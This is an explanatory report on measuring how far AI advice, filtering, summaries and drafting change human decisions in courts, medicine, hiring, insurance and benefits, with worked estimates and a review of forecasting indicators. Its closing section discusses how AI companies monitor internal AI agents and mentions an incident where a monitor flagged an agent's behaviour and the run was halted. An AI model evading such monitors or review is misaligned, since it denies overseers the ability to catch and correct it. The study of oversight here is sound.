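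The judges departed from the advice systematically. Young people have high risk scores because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four points relative to older ones, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 15. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) take these departures as a sign that judges were pursuing aims other than the one the tool was designed to serve.

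Virginia designed its score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those with high scores, yet average sentences for sex offenders fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame if someone they treated leniently reoffended. An agreement rate could not reveal this kind of influence, because the tool never recommended a shorter sentence.

New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after the state adopted a risk assessment tool. But the tool was part of a much broader bail reform, and the state's judges owe their posts to governors who supported that reform, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar problem in a review of 22 before-and-after studies from several places. Together, the studies suggested that risk assessments reduce incarceration, but more than half had serious risks of bias.

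### Medicine and hiring

Researchers have run unusually good experiments on risk scores in courts, but bail decisions are a small part of all consequential decisions. One of the largest medical trials of AI is Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which included about 106,000 women and published its detection results in 2025. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest scores.

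With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled 2.1% of women for further tests when using AI and 1.9% when not. By the bounds formula, screening with AI changed the recall decision for between 0.2% and 4% of women.

That range is far narrower than the one for bail because radiologists recall so few women in either group. A small share of decisions can still matter a great deal, since radiologists found over a quarter more cancers under the new procedure. The trial has no override rate because the software gave radiologists a risk score and marks on the image, not an instruction to recall. The comparison covers the whole new procedure, including the loss of a second reader for most women, so it doesn't isolate the effect of showing one radiologist an AI output.

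The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment in 2025 with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice system. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer, which is only about one extra offer per 100 applicants because most applicants in both groups got no offer.

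The recruiters had no recommendation to accept or reject, so again there is no override rate. As in the bail trials, the net effect is only the minimum share of decisions that changed.

### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate is often the only figure an organisation has. A low rate can mean that the advice is good, that officials defer to it even when they have doubts, or that nobody really reviews it. In each of three invented benefits offices, officials reject 2% of the software's recommendations.

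| | Good advice | Deference | No real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that officials reject | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Decisions that match when the advice is hidden | 97% | 75% | 75% |
| Files that officials open before deciding | 98% | 95% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations that officials catch | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Hiding the advice in some cases shows that the software changed at least 1% of decisions in the first office and at least 23% in the other two. Computer records of opened files then show whether staff reviewed the cases and deferred to the software or didn't review them at all. The last row requires cases where someone knows the recommendation is wrong. An office can create these by inserting errors on purpose, as long as it corrects them before anyone loses a benefit.

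In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault caused a child protection tool to show hotline staff some incorrect risk scores as they decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues recalculated the scores and reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. Staff weren't simply ignoring the tool, because their behaviour had changed when the county introduced it. The finding is good evidence that they were reviewing its recommendations rather than just accepting them, which an override rate could not have shown.

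In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims where the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed off refusals in batches. According to the report, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to proceed.

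If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, it is strong evidence of delegation, because nobody can read a medical file in that time. It doesn't show how many refusals the software caused, because a doctor who spent ten minutes on each claim might have refused nearly all of them under the same policy, or far fewer.

A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families allege that UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used it to cut off care against doctors' advice. The company says the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but allowed the claims of breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. Neither this ruling nor the one in the Cigna case decided whether the allegations were true.

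The families say that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, patients appeal 200 of those refusals, and 180 are overturned. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all refusals. A court or regulator could get a better estimate by having independent doctors review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

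### Do the results carry over to other settings?

Most experiments on AI advice don't involve people who make serious decisions for a living. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies that recruited participants from online work platforms. In 41 of them, the researchers mentioned only a flat payment. A participant who earns $2.50 whether or not the answer is right has little reason to question the advice, whereas a judge who releases someone dangerous may lose an election.

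These differences could make laboratory results too high or too low. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed 7% of their predictions about whether someone would reoffend after seeing an algorithm's advice. The similarity between this figure and the trial results from Wisconsin and Utah is weak evidence that laboratory and courtroom effects are alike, because the 7% includes every change of mind, while the trial figures are minimums.

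Laboratory studies are better at showing how advice affects decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, while others saw recommendations written by the language model GPT-4, which the researchers had set to be right 70% of the time. People who saw recommendations were about as accurate as those without help, but they needed less evidence before saying yes, so they made different mistakes. An employer who measured only accuracy would find no effect, although the tool had changed people's answers.

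In that experiment, people who knew more about the puzzles shifted as much as those who knew less. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, but what is true of keen puzzle solvers may not hold for experienced radiologists. It would take a trial with professionals to settle the question.

A tool's measured influence also depends on whether people choose when to consult it. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about the ten hardest of 100 cases and changes three decisions. The chatbot changed 30% of the decisions it was consulted on but 3% of the total. If the hospital then required advice on every case, the 30% would be a poor forecast of how many decisions would change, because the doctor had felt sure about the other 90. Kentucky's experience suggests that requiring people to consult a tool adds less influence than supporters of the requirement expect.

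The results from risk scores are harder to extend to current language models. The PSA uses nine facts, most of which a judge can already find in the file. A language model can read the whole file, point out something the judge missed and write reasons for its advice. That could make it much more persuasive, but it could also give judges more to disagree with, since they can check an argument more easily than a number. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model on the Dane County cases and found that it classified people less accurately than the officials did. But they tested it as a replacement for the officials, so the result doesn't show how officials would respond to its advice. Models have also improved greatly since 2024.

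Habit may matter as much as the technology. Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of long-term use into two parts. The *immediate effect* is what happens when someone receives advice for the first time, compared with never having it. The *habituation effect* is the difference between receiving advice after long use and receiving it for the first time. The two add up to the global effect defined earlier:

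global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose a new alert raises the share of patients who get a test by eight percentage points in its first week. After a year of false alarms, doctors ignore most alerts and the gain has shrunk to three points. The immediate effect is eight points, the habituation effect is minus five and the global effect is three. A one-week trial would overstate the lasting effect by a factor of nearly three. If doctors came to trust the alerts too much, a short trial would understate the lasting effect.

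The evidence is mixed on whether people rely on a tool more or less as they get used to it. Judges in Virginia appeared to rely on the score less as the years passed, and the change in Kentucky disappeared. By contrast, Benk and Miller's participants who saw plain recommendations needed even less evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten. The court evidence deserves more weight for risk scores, because a set of puzzles that typically took 35 minutes is a poor guide to years on the bench. Neither result is a reliable guide to what happens when people use a language model every day for years, especially if the model keeps improving.

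Repeated exposure also complicates the Dane County result. The same officials saw the PSA in some cases and not in others. If they learned from the printouts which facts the PSA treats as important, they may have applied that knowledge to cases without a printout. That would narrow the gap between the two match rates, and 5.6 points would understate the PSA's effect. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the original researchers looked for such spillovers and found none, but their test may have been too weak to detect them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges with various biases, and examines how those biases and the trial's design change the measured effect.

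Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to randomise the decision-makers. Some have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start using it at different dates, and some lose it at different dates. Comparing new users with long-term users reveals habituation, and researchers can measure the skilling effect described earlier in the group that loses the tool. The design needs many decision-makers, so a county with three bail officials couldn't run such a trial alone.

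### Which effect sizes can be reused

An analyst estimating AI's influence where nobody has run a trial has to borrow a figure from elsewhere. Few figures are suitable, and each applies to a narrow range of decisions.

| Figure | What it measures | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 and 6 points (Wisconsin and Utah) | Minimum share of bail decisions changed by showing a recommendation | American bail decisions with a similar score that judges are free to ignore |
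| 6 points (Virginia) | Effect of one recommendation compared with another | Offenders near a cut-off in a similar sentencing system |
| 4 points (Kentucky) | Early rise in releases after a mandate | A check on forecasts that assume full compliance |
| 0.2% to 4% (Sweden) | Share of recall decisions changed by a new screening procedure | Breast screening programmes that normally use two readers |
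| About 1 point (Philippines) | Minimum share of job offers changed by an AI interviewer | High-volume hiring where people make the final decision |

The bail figures are the most reusable because two randomised trials in different court systems produced nearly the same result. But both figures concern one tool, and both are minimums rather than best estimates.

None of the figures here are suitable for child protection, insurance refusals or advice from current language models. In these areas, an analyst who knows only how often an AI output is present has to assume that it could have changed anywhere from none to all of the decisions where it was present.

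Organisations could narrow that range without a large research budget. Dane County needed about 1,900 cases, with the advice hidden in half, to measure the change in the match rate to within four points. An office that hid the advice in only a tenth of its cases would need about 5,300 cases for the same precision. A large benefits agency or insurer handles that many in a few days, though it would have to repeat the test every year or so to find out whether its staff had begun to rely on the software more.

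## Influence before the decision, through filtering, summarising and drafting

The trials in the previous section tested AI outputs that decision-makers could see. AI can also have an *indirect influence* on a decision before the decision-maker sees the case, by filtering which cases reach them, summarising the file or drafting documents in it. A trial that hides the AI's recommendation in half of the cases would miss this effect, because officials would still work from cases AI had filtered or summarised in both halves.

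Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 40 applications, and a manager hires one person. The personnel file correctly records that a manager made the choice, and it contains no recommendation for the manager to override. Without the software, the recruiter would have read the first 40 applications to arrive. If order of arrival is unrelated to merit, the person hired had a one in ten chance of being among those 40. The ranking therefore changed who got the job in at least nine out of ten such vacancies. If the recruiter would otherwise have read all 400 applications, the ranking might have changed far fewer hires.

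### Filtering job applications

An applicant tracking system is a recruitment database that collects applications, lets recruiters search them, records each candidate's progress and sends emails. Many systems also apply "knockout" rules, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence. None of this requires AI, and a system that only stores applications doesn't score people or recommend decisions. The 99% figure for Fortune 500 companies, which Santoro cites from a Harvard Business School report, therefore counts companies with recruitment software, whether or not it uses AI. Santoro adds that more than 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for first-cut decisions. That figure is closer to a measure of filtering, but it could include employers that make the first cut with knockout rules alone.

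A lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software, has produced better evidence on volumes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used Workday's software. The plaintiffs allege that the software's AI features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say, citing testimony from a Workday witness, that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

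Workday gave an even larger figure when it argued in court that there were too many possible plaintiffs to notify. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join. The figure counts applications rather than people, and includes those sent to employers that had no AI features switched on.

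Most employers may leave these features off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, so about 18% had turned one on. Applying that share to the 356 million applications gives roughly 65 million a year. This estimate is little better than a guess, because the declarations cover only employers where these plaintiffs applied, and employers that switch on AI may receive far more applications than the rest.

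The disputed features filter applicants in different ways. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also considers factors such as location, experience and education, according to PPC Land. Fetch searches past applicants and shows some of them to recruiters filling a new job. Its effects are the hardest to trace, because the people it leaves out never applied for that job and so receive no rejection.

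Some of the plaintiffs' rejections arrived within hours, so they question whether a person reviewed them. A fast rejection suggests delegation to software, but a knockout rule could be just as fast as an AI score. Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled a disputed feature. This is also weak evidence, because when most applications fail anyway, a feature could change who gets the few interviews without changing what a typical applicant experiences.

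The case is still some way from a verdict. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the existing group, arguing that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the people in it. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

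The published material doesn't give the number of applicants the AI scored or the number who missed out on a job because of it. The first number could probably be found, because Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up the match it reported for an applicant. Researchers with access to those records could also estimate the AI's influence by comparing who got interviews at employers that had turned a feature on with who got them at similar employers that had not yet done so.

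### Summaries that come before the evidence

A summary removes no cases from consideration, but it changes what the decision-maker knows about each one. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this depends on whether people read the summary before or after the material it condenses. They showed 278 American adults four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend and rated it three times, using five-point scales for both their opinion of it and how likely they were to buy it.

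Participants first rated the product after seeing the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews, rated the product again, saw four actual reviews and gave a final rating. The others saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers also varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, so the two sometimes conflicted. To make pairs of summaries that covered the same points, they reversed the verdicts in Amazon's AI summaries by hand.

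The table shows how many points on the five-point scale the summary moved participants' opinions in its own direction. The figures come from the study's statistical model.

| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative summary** | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| **Positive summary** | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A negative summary had more than twice the effect when it came first. Positive summaries did little in either position, perhaps because the seller's description had already made people feel positive about the product. Order made much less difference to the reviews' influence. When the summary and reviews conflicted, participants moved further towards the reviews.

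The participants were also poor judges of what had changed their ratings. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had shifted their rating further. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. Helpfulness and influence aren't quite the same, but the result suggests that a survey asking officials whether AI summaries affect their decisions would underestimate the effect.

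These effects can't be carried over directly to courts or benefits offices. Participants earned $2.50 and bought nothing, and a change from "likely" to "very likely" might not alter a real purchase. Many of the summaries also contradicted the reviews by design, whereas an accurate summary would usually agree with the file. The importance of reading the original probably does carry over. A caseworker who is given a misleading summary has a chance to correct the first impression only if they also read the claimant's file, but the decision will be recorded as their own either way.

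An office could run a version of this experiment on real claims by giving some caseworkers no summary, others a summary before they read the file, and the rest a summary afterwards. Comparing decisions across the three groups would show whether summaries affect decisions and whether showing them after the file reduces that effect.

### Estimating how much text AI helped to write

AI also helps to write the documents that decision-makers read and the ones they issue. Few authors declare this, so researchers estimate it from word choice. Language models use some words much more often than people do. The method works on a whole collection of documents and doesn't try to identify individual ones:

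1. Researchers collect documents from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People wrote almost all of these without a language model.
2. They have a model write documents of the same kind. For consumer complaints, as *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes, the model reduces a real complaint to bullet points and then expands them into a new text.
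3. They count how often each word appears in the human set and in the AI set.
4. They count the same words in new documents and find the mixture of human and AI text that best matches.

For a single word, the last step is simple algebra. If *a* is the share of AI text, then

observed frequency = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency

a = (observed − human) ÷ (AI − human)

Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences, 6% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in this year's complaints. Then *a* is (2 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1), or 20%. A single word could easily mislead, since it may become popular for other reasons, so researchers use many words and choose the value of *a* that makes the observed frequencies most likely. They can test the method on mixtures of human and AI sentences in known proportions, and on documents from before ChatGPT, where *a* should be close to zero.

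*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to four kinds of document. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used a different method for complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts. It scores each complaint on three features of its style and flags those above a threshold. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so the study subtracts the share of older complaints that it flags. For example, if it flagged 5% of older complaints and 19% of newer ones, the net share would be 14%.

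| Documents | Latest data | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | August 2024 | 17.7% of text |
| Company press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% of text |
| Press releases by United Nations country teams | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% of text |
| Job postings by small firms | October 2023 | About 5–10% of text |
| Federal court complaints by people without lawyers | September 2025 | 13.9% of complaints since ChatGPT's release |

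The first four figures are shares of text, so 17.7% could mean that AI wrote about a sixth of the complaints entirely or half of the text in about a third of them. The method also estimated that AI wrote 1.5% of the text in complaints from before ChatGPT, which shows its false positive rate. The court figure excludes complaints on standard forms, where AI wording is harder to detect, and covers only civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory". It is also an average over nearly three years, so the current share may be well above it.

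The estimates from 2024 are probably out of date as well. AI text spread quickly through the first three collections in 2023 and then levelled off. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people willing to use AI may already have started, but also that newer models' writing may be harder to tell from human prose. If the second explanation is right, the apparent plateau hides continued growth. Heavy editing also hides AI use, because it removes the words that the method looks for.

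A more basic limit is that the method detects whether AI worded a document, not whether it shaped the judgement behind it. A borrower who knows what a bank did wrong may ask a chatbot only to improve the grammar, and the complaint will look like AI text. An official may ask a chatbot whether to uphold that complaint, follow the advice and write two plain sentences of explanation. The method would miss this, although AI decided the outcome. Most of the documents in the table also come before a decision or announce something unrelated to one. Refusal letters and written judgments would be more informative, but the AI share would still measure how much of the stated reasons AI wrote, not how often it chose the result.

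Drafting can affect decisions even when judges make them without AI, by changing which cases are brought. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% after it. The average number they filed rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter. Their share had barely changed from year to year before ChatGPT, then grew by about three percentage points a year. The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase, although the study can't prove it. If AI prompted even half of the extra cases, judges would be ruling on more than 1,100 cases a quarter that nobody would otherwise have brought, about 3% of all the civil cases in the data.

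Courts dismissed 61% of the complaints with signs of AI drafting and 54% of the others. People with weak cases may be more likely to need a chatbot because no lawyer will represent them, so the difference doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse.

Counts of AI mistakes in court are a poor guide to how common AI drafting is. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI "hallucinations", such as citations of cases that don't exist. Of these matters, 1,264 are from 2026. The tracker includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it misses lawyers who draft with AI but check every citation. It also has no total number of filings to compare the errors with.

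### Does indirect influence have a limit?

One objection to counting this kind of influence is that there is no clear place to stop. Judges find precedents with search engines, and lenders compare incomes in spreadsheets. If every tool that affects what people know counts as shaping their decisions, the share of decisions shaped will be close to 100% in any modern office and useless for comparing offices or years.

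The usual remedy would be to count only cases where an AI output selects or ranks what the decision-maker sees. The court in the Workday case drew a similar line. An applicant belongs to the group only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and that result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The court excluded applicants whom the software sorted only by criteria the employer had picked, reasoning that Workday's product would then be no different from an Excel spreadsheet.

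This rule rightly excludes spreadsheets and spelling checkers, and it includes AI summaries because they select facts from a file. It works less well for search engines, which rank what a judge sees. An analyst could exclude them by counting only systems that select or rank the people, cases or evidence in the current matter. But that would also exclude a legal research tool that shows a judge the precedents for only one side, which could easily change a ruling. Complaints drafted with a chatbot are another borderline case, because the chatbot may have chosen which facts to include but the plaintiff decided to file. It is better to report search tools and chatbot-drafted complaints separately than to add them to the main figure or ignore them.

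The rule identifies decisions where indirect influence is possible, but it doesn't show whether that influence occurred. Recording how many items the system ranked and how many the decision-maker opened would help to show this. A recruiter who opens 40 of 400 applications has relied on the software to screen out the other 360. A recruiter who opens all 400 could still be swayed by their order, as the shoppers in Wang and colleagues' study were, but has at least seen the applications the software ranked low.

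## Combining the sources into an estimate, and choosing indicators for forecasts

The practical way to estimate the share of decisions that AI changes is to take one rate each from surveys, vendors' records, case files and experiments, and multiply them. Each source covers only part of the process linking an organisation's software to a person's outcome, so none of those described so far gives the share by itself.

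### A worked estimate for hiring

Suppose a country's employers receive 10,000 job applications, and we want to know how many applicants would have had a different result (interview or rejection) without AI. The figures below are invented, but each is measurable.

| Step | Rate | Applications left | Who could supply the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's software includes an AI screening tool | 90% | 9,000 | Software companies, surveys of employers |
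| The employer has switched the tool on | 50% of those | 4,500 | Software companies |
| The recruiter consults its output on the applicant | 60% of those | 2,700 | Logs of what recruiters opened |
| The output changes the result | 10% of those | 270 | An experiment |

Multiplying the rates gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.027, so AI changes an estimated 2.7% of results. The first rate alone would support an accurate report that AI tools cover 90% of applications, a figure 33 times as large.

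In practice, an analyst would know the last three rates only roughly. The next table gives a plausible range for each and shows how much the estimate changes when only that rate varies.

| Step | Best guess | Range | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on | 50% | 30–80% | 1.6–4.3% |
| Consulted | 60% | 40–90% | 1.8–4.1% |
| Changes the result | 10% | 5–30% | 1.4–8.1% |
| All three together | | | 0.5–19% |

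The top of the combined range is 36 times the bottom. Uncertainty about how often a consulted output changes the result accounts for a factor of six, and uncertainty about the other two rates together accounts for another factor of six. Learning the first rate exactly would therefore narrow the range as much as learning both of the others exactly, but it is the only one of the three that surveys, logs and registers can't supply.

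The full range of 0.5% to 19% is pessimistic, because the estimate reaches either end only if all three rates are at their low ends or all three are at their high ends. If each rate's range has a 90% chance of containing the true rate and the errors are unrelated, the combined 90% range is about 1% to 10%. This calculation adds the squared widths of the three ranges on a logarithmic scale. But the errors may well be related. An employer that chooses to switch a tool on probably has recruiters who consult it and take it seriously, so an analyst who has underestimated one rate may have underestimated them all. It is safer to publish the wider range and give the narrower one with its assumptions.

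Even one real figure can change the estimate a lot. In the Workday lawsuit, the plaintiffs' declarations suggested that about 18% of employers had switched on a disputed AI feature. If those employers also received about 18% of applications, the estimate would fall from 2.7% to about 1%.

### Starting each rate from the cases that remain

The multiplication works only if each rate applies to the cases left over from the step before. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given that":

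P(changed) = P(covered) × P(on | covered) × P(consulted | on) × P(changed | consulted)

The easiest mistake is to count a step twice. If a survey finds that recruiters consulted an AI output on 27% of all applications, that figure already accounts for employers that have no tool or have left it off. An analyst who multiplies it by the 90% and the 50% again will get 12% for presence and 1.2% for influence, both less than half the correct figures.

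A rate can also come from the wrong mix of cases. Suppose half of the 4,500 applications with the tool on go to large employers, whose recruiters always consult it, and half to small ones, whose recruiters consult it a fifth of the time. Its output changes the result in 4% of consultations at large employers and 16% at small ones. The simple average of these rates is the 10% in the table. But large employers account for 2,250 of the 2,700 consultations, so the tool changes 162 results, which is 6% of consultations and 1.6% of all applications. Applying the 16% rate from an experiment run only at small employers to every consultation would have given 4.3% of all applications.

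The chain also leaves out any influence on the 7,300 applications where no recruiter consulted the output. If the software set the order in which recruiters opened applications, and that order changed the result for 3% of the 7,300, the total would rise by 219 results and the estimate would be 4.9%. An analyst who can't measure such indirect influence should say that the 2.7% covers only consulted outputs.

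### An audit that would narrow the range

A random audit could replace most of these guesses with measurements. Suppose a labour regulator draws 2,000 applications at random from the recruitment software companies' records, and settings and logs show that a recruiter opened an AI output for 540 of them. That is 27%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. This single sample would measure the first three steps together, so the estimate would not depend on whether three separate sources covered the same employers.

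The last step requires recruiters to decide some cases before they see the AI output. When a recruiter clicks to open the output, the software asks for a decision first in a randomly chosen share of cases. It has already scored the applicant and stored the result, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. After the recruiter records a decision, the output appears and the recruiter can revise that decision. If recruiters revise 60 of 600 decisions, the rate is 10%, give or take 2.4 points. Combining the two measurements gives a range of about 2.0% to 3.4%, compared with 0.5% to 19% before the audit. At five minutes for each extra decision, the 600 cases would take 50 hours of recruiters' time.

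Those margins allow only for chance and assume the 600 decisions are independent. If ten recruiters made all of them, the true margin would be wider. Recruiters may also work differently when they know the tool's output is coming, as committees in the Colombian bank trial did when they knew a score was coming. And recruiters who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which would make the tool look less influential than it is.

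Two comparison groups would help to detect both problems. Recruiters in one group see the tool's output as usual, while those in the other know in advance that they won't see it. Suppose decisions match the tool 83% of the time in the first group and 75% in the second. By the bounds formula, the tool changed between 8% and 42% of decisions, and the 10% from the revised decisions is within that range. If recruiters had revised only 3%, which is below the 8% minimum, the auditors would know that asking for a first decision had changed the recruiters' behavior.

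Repeated use causes a subtler error. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising case by case gives a biased answer if people's reliance on a tool depends on how often they have seen it before. In their simplest model of growing trust, the chance that a decision matches the tool rises by a fixed amount when the output is visible, plus an amount that depends on past exposure:

rise in match rate = immediate effect + habit effect × share of past cases with the output visible

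If seeing the output has an immediate effect of six points and a habit effect of eight, a recruiter who always sees it ends up 14 points more likely to match it. In a trial that hides the output half the time, recruiters have seen it in only half of their past cases, so the measured rise is 6 + 8 × 0.5 = 10 points. Hiding it in a tenth of cases gives 13.2. An ongoing audit should therefore hide the output rarely, although it will then need more cases in total for the same margin of error. The model leaves out any change in recruiters' skill when the tool is taken away, and an audit that rarely hides the output won't detect one.

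To measure skill loss as well, an employer could use Wang and Baiocchi's staggered design, in which recruiters gain or lose the tool on different dates. Their illustration has 20 decision-makers over five periods. Five periods require at least ten people, one for each possible schedule, but results from only ten would be very imprecise.

### Six tests for a forecasting indicator

An audit gives the level of influence once. Forecasters need a number that somebody will publish again, in the same form, on a known date. A good indicator would pass six tests:

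1. It has a fixed definition, so a change in the figure reflects a change in the world.
2. Its denominator is known, and preferably consists of decisions.
3. Somebody publishes it regularly.
4. It has room to move. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, note that the spread of many technologies follows an S-shaped curve, so a series near the top will be almost flat whatever happens next.
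5. It is linked to influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper about an AI that acts only by giving advice, requires a measure of the AI's power to be exactly zero when its messages have no effect on anything. An agreement rate fails this test, because people can agree with advice they ignored.
6. It is hard to game by anyone who would like it to be higher or lower.

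The table applies the tests to six candidates.

| Indicator | Fixed definition | Denominator | Published | Room to move | Link to influence | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in "at least one function" (McKinsey) | No | Survey respondents | Yearly | Almost none | Very weak | Partly |
| Census series on business use | Broken in 2025 | Businesses | Every two weeks | Yes | Very weak | Mostly |
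| Share of decisions with no human review | Only if "review" is defined | Decisions | Rarely | Depends on the domain | Measures delegation | No |
| Override rate | Yes | Reviewed recommendations | Rarely | Little once it is low | Ambiguous | No |
| Review time per case | Yes, from logs | Reviewed cases | Rarely | Yes | Weak | No |
| Randomised effect, by domain | Yes, if the design stays the same | Decisions | No | Yes | Direct | Mostly |

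The indicators already published on a regular schedule have little to do with influence, and nobody regularly publishes the one that measures it directly.

McKinsey's figure is the least useful for forecasts because it could stay near its ceiling even if the share of decisions changed by AI doubled or halved.

The share of decisions that no human reviews is the best candidate indicator that an organisation could produce from its own records, but it depends heavily on the choice of denominator. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI companies have disclosed about the AI agents that do their internal research and engineering. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and staff review about 50. That is 0.05% of flagged transcripts but at most 0.0001% of all transcripts, and neither figure is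 a share of decisions. An organisation could also lower its unreviewed share by requiring staff to open each file for a second.

Organisations can publish rules for human review more easily than records of it. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep permission lists, which set out the actions AI systems may take and what level of human approval, if any, each one needs. The list would show when a company stopped requiring approval for, say, launching a large training run, but it records only what the company intends. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues for recording *enacted delegation*, or how responsibility actually shifts between a person and an AI system during a task. It adds that someone who delegates widely but quickly catches and reverses mistakes may be overseeing the AI better than someone who delegates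 little and checks nothing. Organisations that publish the share of decisions that go unreviewed should therefore also publish how often, and how soon, staff reversed an AI decision.

Planted errors, suggested earlier for a benefits office, would make an override rate more informative. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to mix deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents in with the real ones and report the share that staff reject. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. The resulting catch rate is hard to dispute but probably too high, because people look harder when they suspect a test. The test also has to stay equally difficult from year to year, because otherwise a fall in the catch rate could mean that the planted flaws had become subtler.

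"Review time" can mean the time a person spends on a case or the time until somebody deals with it. The 1.2 seconds per claim in the Cigna report is the first kind, and it was alarming because it was so short. For the second kind, Pistillo and colleagues would treat a lengthening delay as the warning sign, because it could mean that a surge of problems had overwhelmed the reviewers. A forecasting question about "review time" would have three possible answers for an OpenAI incident that they describe: a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

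No organisation yet repeats a randomised test every year in the same domain. If a benefits agency did, forecasters would have a series that met nearly every criterion for a good indicator. Its weakness would be that deskilling can raise the measured effect from year to year.

Pairs of indicators are harder to misread than single ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work. Either trend alone might be harmless, but the two together would be worrying.

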